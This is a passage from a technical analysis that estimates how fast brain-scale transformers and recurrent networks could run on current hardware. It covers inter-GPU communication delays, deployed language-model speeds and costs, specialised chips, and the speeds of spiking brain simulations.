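This estimate extrapolates by a factor of 185, from the largest model in the PaLM measurements, which had 540 billion parameters, to one with 100 trillion. No one has run a transformer of this kind at that size. The result depends heavily on the number of layers and on how delay grows across a thousand or more GPUs.

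The result agrees with Cannell's forecast of real-time speed at best, but he blamed the von Neumann bottleneck. On 1,250 GPUs, the simple formula gives 24 milliseconds for reading memory and 110 for exchanges between chips, so communication limits the speed more than memory does.

### Delays measured since 2025

Davies and colleagues assumed that each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds for any number of chips from 16 to 128, whereas Erdil's ring formula gives 21 microseconds for 128 GPUs. Davies's team calculated that Llama 3 70B could reach 2,100 tokens a second on 128 chips, nine times Erdil's maximum. They also assumed 8-bit weights, slightly faster memory and three exchanges per layer instead of four, but the shorter delay makes the largest difference.

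Recent measurements within a single group of linked GPUs come much closer to the shorter figure. In *Every μs Matters*, Shen, Korzh and colleagues (2026) tested a system of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs connected by NVLink, a fast switched network. Each GPU can send its partial result directly to all the others, so an exchange takes one step regardless of how many GPUs take part. They calculated that the hardware needs at least 1.404 microseconds per exchange, based on two round trips between a GPU and its own cache, measured at 0.306 microseconds each, and one write to another GPU's memory, measured at 0.792 microseconds.

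Their software took 2.37 microseconds on four GPUs, compared with 11.0 for the older ring method. With 64 GPUs, the delay was still within about 70% of the minimum, or roughly 2.4 microseconds. Erdil's ring formula gives 14 microseconds for a model spread over 64 GPUs, even though only eight of them take part in each exchange.

The 64-GPU result is for messages of 128 bytes. In a brain-scale model with the usual proportions of a transformer, each exchange would carry about 300 kilobytes and take longer. The delay also stays this low only among GPUs that share an NVLink network, which connects at most 72 of them. Nvidia announced software that cuts the delay for small messages by a factor of up to nine, but only within such a group. Since 72 Nvidia B300 chips hold about 21 terabytes, a brain-scale network at one byte per weight would need five groups, and some of its exchanges would have to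 cross the slower links between them.

Newer chips don't necessarily exchange results faster. *flash-comm* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) measured a one-kilobyte exchange at 2.54 microseconds on H100s, 2.46 on H200s and 3.33 on the newer B300s. Much of the delay comes from checking that the data is ready. On the B300s, a separate signal to confirm that every GPU had reached the same point took 4.33 microseconds, longer than the exchange itself. Taneja and colleagues also found that this synchronisation takes most of the time in small exchanges.

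In ordinary use, exchanges between GPUs take a much smaller share of the time than the two thirds at Erdil's optimum. Wang and colleagues profiled a workload in which exchanges took 1.68 of the 14.73 milliseconds per step, or 11%. *A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (2026) gives a share of up to 19% on eight GPUs. Operators usually spread a model over far fewer GPUs than would make it run fastest, so the GPUs spend most of their time reading memory, and removing communication delay speeds the model up only a little. Shen and colleagues developed faster exchanges that shortened the time per token by 7 to 13%. Someone who wanted the fastest possible single mind would use many more GPUs, and removing the delay would then help much more.

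### One exchange per step

A brain-scale network doesn't have to be a transformer. Cannell's recurrent network takes one step every 10 milliseconds of brain time, and its chips could exchange signals once per step. The exchanges then limit its speed to

maximum speed-up = brain time per step / delay per exchange

If an exchange takes 10 microseconds, the network can't run more than 1,000 times faster than real time. Many simulations update each neuron every millisecond of simulated time, which lowers the limit to 100 times.

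The two designs differ in how many exchanges they need for the same amount of thought. The 400-layer transformer makes 1,600 exchanges per token, or 12,800 per second of inner speech at 8 tokens a second. The recurrent network makes 100 exchanges per second of brain time with 10-millisecond steps, or 1,000 with 1-millisecond steps. The table gives the maximum speed-up for each, counting only the time spent on exchanges.

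| Delay per exchange | Basis | Transformer, 400 layers (× real time) | Recurrent, 10 ms step (× real time) | Recurrent, 1 ms step (× real time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 µs | Hardware minimum on GB200 | 56 | 7,100 | 710 |
| 2.4 µs | 64 GPUs in one NVLink group | 33 | 4,200 | 420 |
| 10 µs | Round figure | 8 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 69 µs | Erdil's ring formula, 1,250 GPUs | 1.1 | 146 | 15 |

We can therefore learn little about a network built like a brain by extrapolating from language models to human speed. The table's first column also shows that even a very deep transformer could run tens of times faster than real time if engineers kept delays across several groups of GPUs as short as they are within a single group.

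The number of weights affects the delay only indirectly, because a larger network needs more chips, while depth affects it directly. In Erdil's formula, doubling the number of layers doubles the time per token. Doubling the width of every layer quadruples the number of weights but increases the time per token by only about 60%. A transformer with 100 trillion weights in 40 layers instead of 400 would reach about 37 tokens a second instead of 8. Nobody knows whether such a shallow network could think as well.

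A network's wiring determines which chips have to wait for each other. In a transformer, all the chips have to finish exchanging results before the next multiplication can begin. In a network wired like a brain, most signals come from neighbouring chips and can arrive in a single hop, however large the cluster is. The brain's own signals are slow, which leaves some time for long connections. A signal that takes 5 milliseconds to cross a real brain has 50 microseconds to cross a cluster that runs 100 times faster.

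The recurrent network's limit of 1,000 times real time accounts only for communication delay, and other limits are lower. Based on the earlier estimate of traffic between GPUs, the links would allow 18 to 180 times real time. The GPUs also have to read their weights at each step. If 3,300 H100s read only the 1% of synapses active in a 10-millisecond step, they need 90 microseconds at full bandwidth. The full model's formula adds about 52 microseconds for an exchange among that many GPUs, which limits the network to about 70 times real time. If the GPUs had to read every weight at each step, this would take 9 milliseconds, and the network would run at about real time.

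### Fewer waits per token

Designers of language models can also reduce the number of exchanges per token. Speculative decoding does this by having a small model guess several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. If the large model gives a token at least as high a probability as the small one did, the program keeps it. Otherwise, the program keeps it with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement from a corrected distribution. The resulting text has exactly the same statistical distribution as text from the large model alone.

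If each guess has a chance a of being accepted and the small model makes g guesses, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as

(1 − a^g) / (1 − a)

For pairs of Llama models, he found acceptance rates of 70 to 90%. At 80%, five guesses yield about 3.4 tokens per pass. With Llama 3 8B guessing for Llama 3 70B at the maximum speeds in his table, output would rise from 234 to about 355 tokens a second. The gain is smaller than 3.4-fold because the small model also takes time to write its guesses. Larger models benefit more. In the full model, speculative decoding roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, at a similar price.

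At brain scale, finding a suitable small model would be harder. The acceptance rates come from pairs in which one model is about ten times as large as the other. At that ratio, a 100-trillion-parameter model would need a small model with 10 trillion parameters, and by the square-root rule each of the small model's guesses would take about 40 milliseconds. Using it would raise the speed only from 8 to about 10 tokens a second. A much smaller model could guess faster, but the large model would presumably reject more of its guesses. With an 80% acceptance rate, even instant guesses would yield at most five tokens per pass of the large model, on average.

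Another method is to run the two parts of each layer side by side. In a standard transformer, the feedforward block waits for the attention block's output. In PaLM, both blocks work from the same input and the model adds their outputs, which can reduce the exchanges per layer from four to two. For the brain-scale transformer, Erdil's simple formula then gives about 13 tokens a second instead of 8. The measured benefit is smaller, as each step took only 14% longer when Pope and colleagues put the two parts of PaLM back in sequence. But they used a batch of 512, so the chips spent more of their time on arithmetic and data transfer than they would for one mind.

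Even standard transformers need only two exchanges per layer when split across a few GPUs, according to *Characterizing Parallelism Strategies in LLM Inference* (2026). If the GPUs divide the first feedforward matrix by its outputs and the second by its inputs, each GPU can do the second multiplication using its own results from the first. With more than about 16 chips, Pope and colleagues found it more efficient to divide matrices by both inputs and outputs, despite the additional exchanges.

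Mixture-of-experts models mainly reduce the time spent reading weights. In Erdil's full model, with speculative decoding, DeepSeek-V3 reaches 215 tokens a second on 14 GPUs. Llama 3.1 405B, which has fewer parameters but uses all of them for every token, reaches 122 tokens a second on 48 GPUs. But reading fewer weights doesn't help much if just as many GPUs take part in every exchange of data. If the brain-scale transformer on 1,250 GPUs read only 3% of its weights for each token, its speed would rise from 7.5 to about 9 tokens a second.

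The gain is larger if each token goes only to the GPUs that hold its active experts, because the other GPUs can then store their weights without having to process that token. Each layer with experts still needs one exchange to send the token out and another to collect the results. DeepSeek R1 has 61 layers and needs about 120 such exchanges per token, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. At 10 microseconds each, they would take 1.2 milliseconds, which would limit the model to about 800 tokens a second without speculative decoding.

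## How fast deployed language models run

Commercial language models ordinarily run well below these limits. In November 2026, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced about 65 to 95 tokens a second, roughly ten times as fast as inner speech. Customers can pay for more speed, and a few specialised machines and unusual models reach about 1,000 tokens a second or more.

### Ordinary service

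The table shows how fast each model sends its answer to a customer. The speeds come from the *LLM Leaderboard* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, as of 4 November 2026. The score is the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, coding and science. The effort settings in brackets control how much a model reasons before it answers. "Open" means anyone can download the weights. Real time is inner speech at 8 tokens a second.

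| Model | Developer | Score | Tokens per second | × real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | Google | 60 | 89 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Anthropic | 59 | 94 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | OpenAI | 57 | 67 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | Anthropic | 49 | 70 | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) | DeepSeek (open) | 33 | 165 | 21 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | Z AI (open) | 32 | 86 | 11 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia (open) | 14 | 428 | 54 |

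Measured against Korba's rate for full sentences, 93 tokens a second, the three leading models run at 0.7 to 1.0 times real time.

These speeds change from week to week. Artificial Analysis measured GPT-6 Astra at 71 tokens a second on 28 October and 67 a week later. By 23 November, after OpenAI had released a successor, the speed seems to have fallen to about 45, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. Sources can differ by much more. The leaderboard gives 123 tokens a second for K2 Horizon, a model with 375 billion parameters, while LLMBase's *AI Model Ranking (LLM Leaderboard)* gives 1,067. This ninefold gap probably reflects different hosts or hardware.

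Model size explains little of the variation in speed. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, ran at 35 tokens a second, Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, ran at 89, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion, ran at 160. Each operator decides how many chips to use and how many customers' requests to process together, and those decisions can easily affect speed more than an eightfold difference in size.

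### Paying for speed

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell a fast mode, which they advertise as running at up to 2.5 times the normal speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes the company's version as the same model in a faster configuration, with no change in its abilities. The table lists prices in dollars per million tokens, for input and then output.

| Model | Period | Standard price | Fast price | Price ratio |
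|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 5 / 25 | 30 / 150 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | 10 / 50 | 20 / 100 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 8 / 40 | 16 / 80 | 2 |

The February prices come from the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026), the Astra prices from CloudZero, a company that tracks cloud spending, and the latest from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. In nine months, the price of the same advertised speedup fell from six times the normal price to twice. Under Steinhardt's k² rule, a model that runs 2.5 times faster should cost about 1.6 times as much per token, so the newer prices are close to what he expected. But prices also depend on competition and profit margins, so this is only weak support for the rule.

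The measured gain from fast mode is smaller than the advertised one. Vercel, which passes customers' requests on to model providers, recorded a median of 84 tokens a second for GPT-6 Astra's fast mode. That is 1.25 times the speed Artificial Analysis measured at the max setting in early November, and 1.65 times the 51 tokens a second Artificial Analysis measured at medium, the default. The two companies measure different traffic, so the ratios are rough, but neither is close to the advertised 2.5. If Claude Opus 5.5 did reach the full 2.5-fold gain, it would write 235 tokens a second, or 29 times real time.

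Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines how much faster an operator could go on GPUs, using the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 GPUs. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so in theory it reads all the weights in 0.87 milliseconds.

Epoch then fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs of the model's predecessor, Kimi K2.5. The GPUs achieved about 30% of their advertised bandwidth, and each step took about 5 milliseconds beyond the time needed for memory reads and arithmetic. Epoch attributes this overhead to communication delay, scheduling work on the chips and uneven loads among the experts. Reading all the weights at 30% of advertised bandwidth takes 2.9 milliseconds, and adding the overhead brings each step to about 8 milliseconds, which gives a speed of 127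 tokens a second.

Serving a single user requires reading only the active experts, which takes almost no time, but the overhead remains. At 5 milliseconds a step, the overhead limits the rate to 200 tokens a second, or 25 times real time. Epoch estimates that the best speculative decoding triples the rate, which would raise it to about 75 times real time. The 5 milliseconds is an average for runs with different aims, so an engineer who cared only about speed could probably reduce it.

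A separate test gave a similar result. It used vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, to serve the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5 to one user at a time on eight GPUs. The model generated 163 tokens a second, or one every 6.1 milliseconds. Artificial Analysis measured the same model at 59 tokens a second in commercial service. Running a mind alone on its hardware therefore makes it perhaps three times faster.

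### Keeping the weights on the chip

Cerebras and Groq make chips that hold all the weights in on-chip memory. Each Cerebras chip is a whole silicon wafer with more than 50 times the area of an H100. It has 44 GB of on-chip memory and an advertised bandwidth of 21 petabytes a second, about 6,000 times an H100's. At that bandwidth, it can read its entire memory in about 2 microseconds.

The designers give up capacity for this speed. On-chip memory usually needs six transistors per bit, while HBM needs one transistor and one capacitor, and manufacturers can stack HBM in many layers. Even a whole wafer therefore holds only about half as much as the HBM beside one H100. Groq's first chip, which is a normal size, holds 230 MB.

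Cerebras reported running Llama 3.1 405B at 969 tokens a second, or 121 times real time, in an announcement listed in Gwern Branwen's *‘AI hardware’ directory*. Generating each token requires reading all 405 billion weights. In Erdil's full model, H100s run the same network at no more than 122 tokens a second, so Cerebras's wafers are about eight times as fast as the best arrangement of those GPUs.

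Reading weights from memory is no longer the main limit on speed. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 810 GB and needs 19 wafers. Even if the wafers work one after another, they can read all the weights in 39 microseconds, about 4% of the 1.03 milliseconds they spend on each token. The rest must go to arithmetic, moving results within and between wafers, and other overheads.

OpenAI uses the same hardware for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller version of its GPT-5.3-Codex programming model. At Spark's introduction in February 2026, OpenAI gave its speed as more than 1,000 tokens a second, which is at least 125 times real time. OpenAI hasn't published Spark's number of parameters, so the result doesn't show how large a model can run at that speed.

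Taalas, a Canadian start-up, has gone further and made something close to the chip Branwen proposed. Its first chip has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into the circuit, so it doesn't have to load them. The company reports a speed of about 17,000 tokens a second for one user, which is more than 2,000 times real time and about 18 times Erdil's maximum for a model of this size on H100s.

The chip can run only that one model, and Taalas stores most of the weights in 3 or 6 bits, which it acknowledges reduces quality somewhat. A mind built this way couldn't learn by changing its main weights and would have to store anything new in a small additional memory. That would be a serious drawback if Byrnes is right that a human-level AI would have to keep learning.

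The next table shows how many units would be needed to hold a larger model at one byte per weight. For Taalas, the count is instead based on 8 billion weights per chip, the number its first chip holds.

| Hardware | Capacity per unit | Time to read it | Units for 1 trillion weights | Units for 100 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 24 ms | 13 | 1,250 |
| Cerebras wafer | 44 GB | 2 µs | 23 | 2,300 |
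| Groq, first chip | 0.23 GB | 3 µs | 4,300 | 435,000 |
| Taalas, first chip | 8 billion weights | none | 125 | 12,500 |

A trillion-parameter model suits the Cerebras design well. If the model has about 60 layers, each layer takes up about 17 GB and fits on a single wafer. The wafers can then work in turn, and each needs to pass its result on only once per token, for a total of 22 transfers.

On-chip memory removes the delay in reading weights, but it can't give a brain-scale transformer the 2,000-fold speed of a model small enough for one chip. With 400 layers, each layer takes up 250 GB and has to be split across six wafers, 31 Taalas chips or about 1,100 Groq chips. As in the previous section, the exchanges between them limit the speed to 33 times real time if each exchange takes 2.4 microseconds, and 8 times if it takes 10.

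### Writing many tokens at once

A diffusion language model starts with a block of blank or random tokens and improves them all together over a series of passes, rather than writing from left to right. Each pass can finalize several tokens, so the model needs fewer passes than tokens.

Mercury 2.5, a diffusion model from the company Inception, ran at 1,178 tokens a second, or 147 times real time, in tests by Artificial Analysis in early November. Inception claimed 1,009 tokens a second for the earlier Mercury 2 on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, but Artificial Analysis independently measured about 655, according to the news site AI := Driven (2026).

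The quality of these models is harder to establish. The November leaderboard has no intelligence score for Mercury 2.5, and neither a score nor a speed for DiffusionGemma, Google's diffusion model with 26 billion parameters. The only model faster than Mercury 2.5 was Celeris-1, made by Celeris, at 1,581 tokens a second. LLMBase gives it a score of 6.3, compared with 26.5 for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that is itself far behind the leaders. LLMBase's scores are higher than those in the table above and can't be compared with them directly.

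Tokens per second is also a poor measure of a diffusion model's serial speed. In an ordinary model, each token can depend on the one before it, so 100 tokens can record a chain of 100 steps. Tokens that a diffusion model settles in the same pass can't build on one another. If each pass settled ten tokens, Mercury 2.5 would make only about 118 passes a second, little more than the number of steps Claude Opus 5.5 takes. It would write much faster than Opus, but it wouldn't finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner.

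### Ten minutes for an answer

Tokens are an imperfect measure of thinking speed even for ordinary models, because they are units of text. A token may be a whole word, part of a rare word or a bracket in a computer program. Most leading models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, including many steps that a person would take without words.

In the November tests, Claude Opus 5.5 at its max setting took 627 seconds to produce the first word of its answer. If it was generating 94 tokens a second all that time, it produced about 59,000 tokens of reasoning, which would take a person two hours in inner speech. But if the answer is 500 tokens long, its average speed including the wait is 0.8 tokens a second, a tenth the speed of inner speech. GPT-6 Astra took 356 seconds to deliver 500 tokens at max and 18 seconds at medium.

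How much faster a model finishes a task therefore depends on two ratios:

speed-up on a task = (model's tokens per second / 8) × (tokens a person would need / tokens the model writes)

A model that runs at twelve times real time but needs twelve times as many words as a person takes just as long to reach an answer. If it needs fewer words than a person, its speed advantage is larger than its token speed suggests.

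The same model at different effort settings shows how little token speed reveals about the time a task takes. Artificial Analysis published these figures for GPT-6 Astra on 23 November:

| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Tokens written in all tests (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 |
| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 |

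The model seems to have written 45 to 49 tokens a second at every setting, but it took six times as long per task at max as at low. Going from xhigh to max raised its score by two points and doubled the time per task.

Differences between models can be even larger. In early November, Beam 1.0, from the company Reflection, wrote 351 tokens a second, about ten times as many as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash, which wrote 33. In Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* of 23 November, Beam took 1.9 minutes per task on average and MiMo took 51.4, 27 times as long, although MiMo scored higher. By then, Artificial Analysis had replaced tokens per second with minutes per task among the leaderboard's headline measures. The highest-scoring entry took 41.5 minutes per task, and the second-highest took 14.1.

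These times include only the writing of tokens. Artificial Analysis leaves out the wait for the first token and other overheads, so the full time is longer when a model has to run a program or search for something.

OpenAI estimated how long its models take to complete whole tasks in simulations based on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates ordinary software. GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and succeeded in 72.6% of them, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and succeeded in 65.7%. OpenAI also rewrote parts of the software its models use to control a computer. These changes and the new model together made tasks in another test, Mind2Web, 1.9 times faster. An agent can evidently finish tasks much sooner even if its model doesn't generate text any faster.

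These results compare models with one another, so they don't measure how fast models are relative to people. A fair comparison would time how long skilled people take to do the same tasks equally well. At max, GPT-6 Astra takes 19 minutes per task and writes about 52,000 tokens, equivalent to nearly two hours of inner speech. A person who solved the same problem in 19 minutes would be just as fast, regardless of the token counts. The tests include repairs to open-source software and professional analysis, many of which would probably take a person much longer.

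Models have a far larger advantage in reading. Epoch AI sent models long extracts from out-of-copyright books, told them to reply at once with a single word, and timed the reply. GPT-6.1 Sol took about 15 seconds to read 850,000 tokens, or 56,000 tokens a second. A skilled reader would take 30 to 40 hours to read that much text, so the model was at least 7,000 times as fast. It wrote at only 74 tokens a second in Artificial Analysis' tests.

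This is the same gap that Cannell found between training and thinking, but measured on a commercial service. A task that is mainly reading can therefore run thousands of times faster than real time. In ordinary service, the leading models work through a long chain of new reasoning only about ten times faster than real time, or less if they are wordy. Reading speed can also depend on the length of the text. An extra 10,000 tokens added 0.14 seconds to GPT-5.6 Sol's time on a text of 100,000 tokens and 0.32 seconds on a text of a million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the increase was 0.13 seconds at both lengths.

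### Ahead of the 2030 forecast

By Steinhardt's measure, the leading models of November 2026 run at 8 to 12 times human speed, which is above his median forecast of 5 times for 2030 but within his range of 0.5 to 20. Fast modes may take some of them past 20. Several systems, including Mercury 2.5, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark and the Taalas chip, have reached the 125-fold speed that he thought an operator could buy at extra cost.

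However, his forecast was about writing speed, and he made it before models routinely wrote thousands of words of reasoning for each answer. He assumed that a model would need about as many words as a person to do the same work. If a model writes ten times as fast as a person but needs ten times as many words, it takes just as long to finish the work.

The forecast also did not cover brain-scale models, and no model in service is known to be close to that size. The largest model on the November leaderboard with a published size was a version of Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. It ran at 39 tokens a second, or five times real time. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion for each token, ran at 81 tokens a second. A brain-scale network would have about 42 times as many parameters as that version of Qwen3.8,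 and more than 1,000 times as many as it uses for each token.

Llama 3.1 405B runs at 969 tokens a second on Cerebras wafers. A transformer with 100 trillion weights would be 247 times larger. If Erdil's square-root rule holds for wafers, it would take about 16 times as long per token and run at roughly 62 tokens a second, or eight times real time.

The other estimate starts from Epoch's 5 milliseconds of overhead per step and the 61 layers of Kimi K2.5. If overhead grows in proportion to depth, a 400-layer network would have 33 milliseconds of overhead per step. That would limit it to 30 tokens a second, or about four times real time, before any gain from speculative decoding.

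Both results are higher than the 8 tokens a second that Erdil's simple formula gave for H100s, but each is extrapolated from a model with at most a hundredth as many weights as a brain-scale one. They suggest that a brain-scale transformer on current hardware would write somewhat faster than a person thinks in words, but much more slowly than the record-holding small models. The results apply only to transformers, and no language-model service runs a recurrent network wired like a brain.

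## How fast brain simulations run

Neuroscientists simulate recurrent networks wired like a brain and publish how long each simulated second takes to compute. These simulations are the closest existing test of spreading a sparse, recurrent network over many chips. Among simulations with as many neurons as a human brain, the fastest with a published speed took 65 seconds to compute one second of brain activity. For a circuit of about 80,000 neurons, the record is 0.044 seconds, or 22.7 times real-time speed.

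### One step of a simulation

Most large simulations use simple integrate-and-fire neurons and advance them all together in short steps, usually 0.1 or 1 millisecond of brain time.

*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) divides the simulation into four phases. First, each processor updates its neurons and notes which of them fired. Second, it packs those spikes into a message. Third, the processors exchange messages. Fourth, each processor looks up the synapses of every neuron that fired and adds their weights to the inputs of the receiving neurons, to take effect after each connection's delay.

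The processors don't always have to exchange spikes at every step. A spike takes time to reach another neuron, so it can't affect neurons on other processors until at least the shortest delay in the network has passed. If that delay is 1 millisecond and each step is 0.1 milliseconds, the processors can exchange spikes once every ten steps. The limit that these exchanges put on speed therefore depends on the shortest delay.

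### Networks the size of a brain

The K computer was Japan's flagship supercomputer in the 2010s. NEST, a widely used simulation program, could run a network of 10^8 neurons and 10^12 randomly connected synapses on it, according to *Supercomputers Ready for Use as Discovery Machines for Neuroscience*.

The way NEST sent spikes was inefficient for larger networks. Every process received a list of all the neurons that had fired, then searched it for neurons with targets in its own part of the network. With thousands of processes, a neuron has few or no targets on any given process, so most of the list was irrelevant. *Extremely Scalable Spiking Neuronal Network Simulation Code* reports that the time spent skipping irrelevant spikes grew in proportion to the number of processes. The paper's solution was to send each spike only to the processes that contain the neuron's targets. Benchmark networks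 have since reached about 10^9 neurons and 10^13 synapses, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025).

Other researchers simulated larger networks by dividing the brain's layered sheets into tiles. *Large-Scale Simulation of a Layered Cortical Sheet of Spiking Network Model* describes a network of 6.04 billion neurons, more than a third of the number in the human cortex. Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki (2020), in *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer*, simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, which contains about 80% of the brain's neurons. Their model reproduced activity seen in animals during a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. The cortical study predicted that exascale machines, about 100 times as powerful as the K computer, would be able to simulate the whole brain.

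The table compares later simulations. A node is one of the linked computers that make up a supercomputer.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Processors | Seconds of computing per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | up to 32 |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not published |
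| Cortical microcircuit | 77,169 | 300 million | 4 Graphcore chips | 0.044 |

The Digital Brain, or Digital Twin Brain, comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. Lu, Du and colleagues derived its wiring from scans of one team member's brain, as described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022). The average connection counts they give for each region add up to only about half of the 47.8 trillion connections. Simulating one second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second, and 118.8 seconds at 30 times a second.

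Four times as many spikes therefore took less than twice as long. Extrapolating to a brain with no spikes gives a time of about 50 seconds. So at 7 Hz, roughly three quarters of the time seems to go to work that doesn't depend on spikes, such as updating 86 billion neurons every millisecond and synchronizing the GPUs. Reading only the active synapses, which in theory offered a hundredfold gain, would have saved little time here.

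The mouse cortex simulation ran 32 times slower than real time on Fugaku, the K computer's successor. Each node handled only about 60 neurons, but the simulation modelled each neuron as a tree of hundreds of connected compartments. GeekWire quotes Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, a member of the team, as calling that speed "quite impressive for a system of this size and complexity".

A simulation can also run slowly because the machine is small. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) cites a model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons, that takes about 200 core-hours on a 768-core machine to simulate ten seconds of activity. If all the cores work throughout, the run lasts about 16 minutes, 94 times slower than real time.

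*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) fulfilled the prediction about exascale machines. The program ran on LineShine, a Chinese machine that took first place in the TOP500 list of supercomputers, according to Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*. LineShine's 18,432 nodes have 11.2 million processor cores, and the program sustained 24.44 petaflops, about 1% of their peak. The computing phase of the main tests took 2,867 to 2,930 seconds, but the paper doesn't say how much brain time was simulated, so nobody can calculate the speed relative to real time.

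### A square millimetre of cortex

Researchers have made much faster progress with a small circuit. In 2014, Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model of the neurons beneath one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 3,900 synapses per neuron. At first, computers took several minutes to simulate one second of its activity. The model became a standard test because every team could run the same network and check the results against the same reference data.

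The table gives measured speeds. The results up to 2023 come from *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), and the 2026 results come from Schöfmann and colleagues. The last column is the computing time for each 0.1-millisecond step. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Year | Hardware | Speed (× real time) | Time per step (µs) |
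|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 server nodes | 0.22 | 458 |
| 2018 | 12 server nodes | 0.41 | 247 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05 | 2,000 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2022 | 1 server node | 1.5 | 67 |
| 2022 | 2 server nodes | 1.9 | 53 |
| 2022 | 345 FPGA nodes | 4.0 | 25 |
| 2023 | 1 RTX 4090 GPU | 3.7 | 27 |
| 2023 | 35 FPGAs | 20 | 5 |
| 2026 | 4 Graphcore IPUs | 22.7 | 4.4 |
| 2026 | 8 Graphcore IPUs | 15.6 | 6.4 |

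On ordinary processors and GPUs, most of the improvement came from better chips. Senk and colleagues found that computing time fell roughly with the square of the chips' feature size, as expected if programs made full use of the extra transistors. The 35 FPGAs were much faster than this trend would predict because their designers gave them a dedicated unit and algorithm for routing spikes. According to Senk and colleagues, ordinary processors at the time took longer just to communicate between nodes than the FPGAs took to complete a whole step.

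Graphcore designed the record-holding chip, the IPU, for machine learning. Each IPU has 1,472 cores, and each core has 624 kilobytes of its own memory. A core can reach any part of that memory in six clock cycles, so reading scattered data takes no longer than reading it in order. With four chips, each core simulates about 13 neurons.

### Where more processors stop helping

Going from three server nodes to twelve made the microcircuit simulation less than twice as fast. In 2022, going from one node to two increased the speed by only about a quarter. Doubling the number of IPUs slowed the simulation by almost a third.

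The four IPUs, the fewest that can hold the network, run 35,328 threads at once. In an average step, a typical thread has fewer than three active synapses to process, but the busiest has about 18, and all the others have to wait for it to finish. Spreading the network over eight IPUs halves the synapses per core, but spikes then have to travel between more chips. Schöfmann and colleagues attribute the record to the network's compact fit in memory and its short communication pathways.

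Modellers reportedly hope to reach 100 times real time. At that speed, each 0.1-millisecond step would have to finish in one microsecond. The microcircuit's shortest delay is also 0.1 milliseconds, so the processors simulating it have to exchange spikes at every step. Even the hardware minimum given earlier, 1.4 microseconds per exchange on Nvidia's GB200s, would limit this network to about 71 times real time if computing took no time at all. A network with a shortest delay of 1 millisecond would need a tenth as many exchanges.

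Larger networks can use many more processors because each processor has more to compute between exchanges of data. With four times as many nodes, CerebroSim's whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times as fast. A model of half a brain scaled almost as well up to 9,216 nodes, but the next doubling made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the nodes finished computing before their communication was done. At the same node count, the whole-brain model gives each node twice as much work, so its gains would presumably fade at around 37,000 nodes, which is more than the 22,680 LineShine has.

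Feng and colleagues had much less trouble adding nodes to simulate more of the brain. A network 128 times as large on 128 times as many nodes took only about 10% longer to simulate.

Their measurements also show that the average message between processors is 357 bytes, while a supercomputer's links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. Each of the 294,912 processes sends spikes to about 19,000 others on average, which counts against the proposal to divide the brain into small cubes that exchange signals only with their six neighbours. Similarly, in the Digital Brain, only two sevenths of the connections to cortical neurons start within the same small block of tissue, and each block connects to about 170 others. Lu and colleagues roughly halved the load on their busiest GPU links by choosing where to put each neuron, but a brain has too many long connections for most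 signals to stay local.

The brain's slow signals help make up for this. In CerebroSim, the average spike has about 76 steps to reach its target. The program sends urgent spikes first and uses spare moments to send later ones early, grouping those that travel the same way into larger packets. This made the whole simulation 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as it was with standard communication methods.

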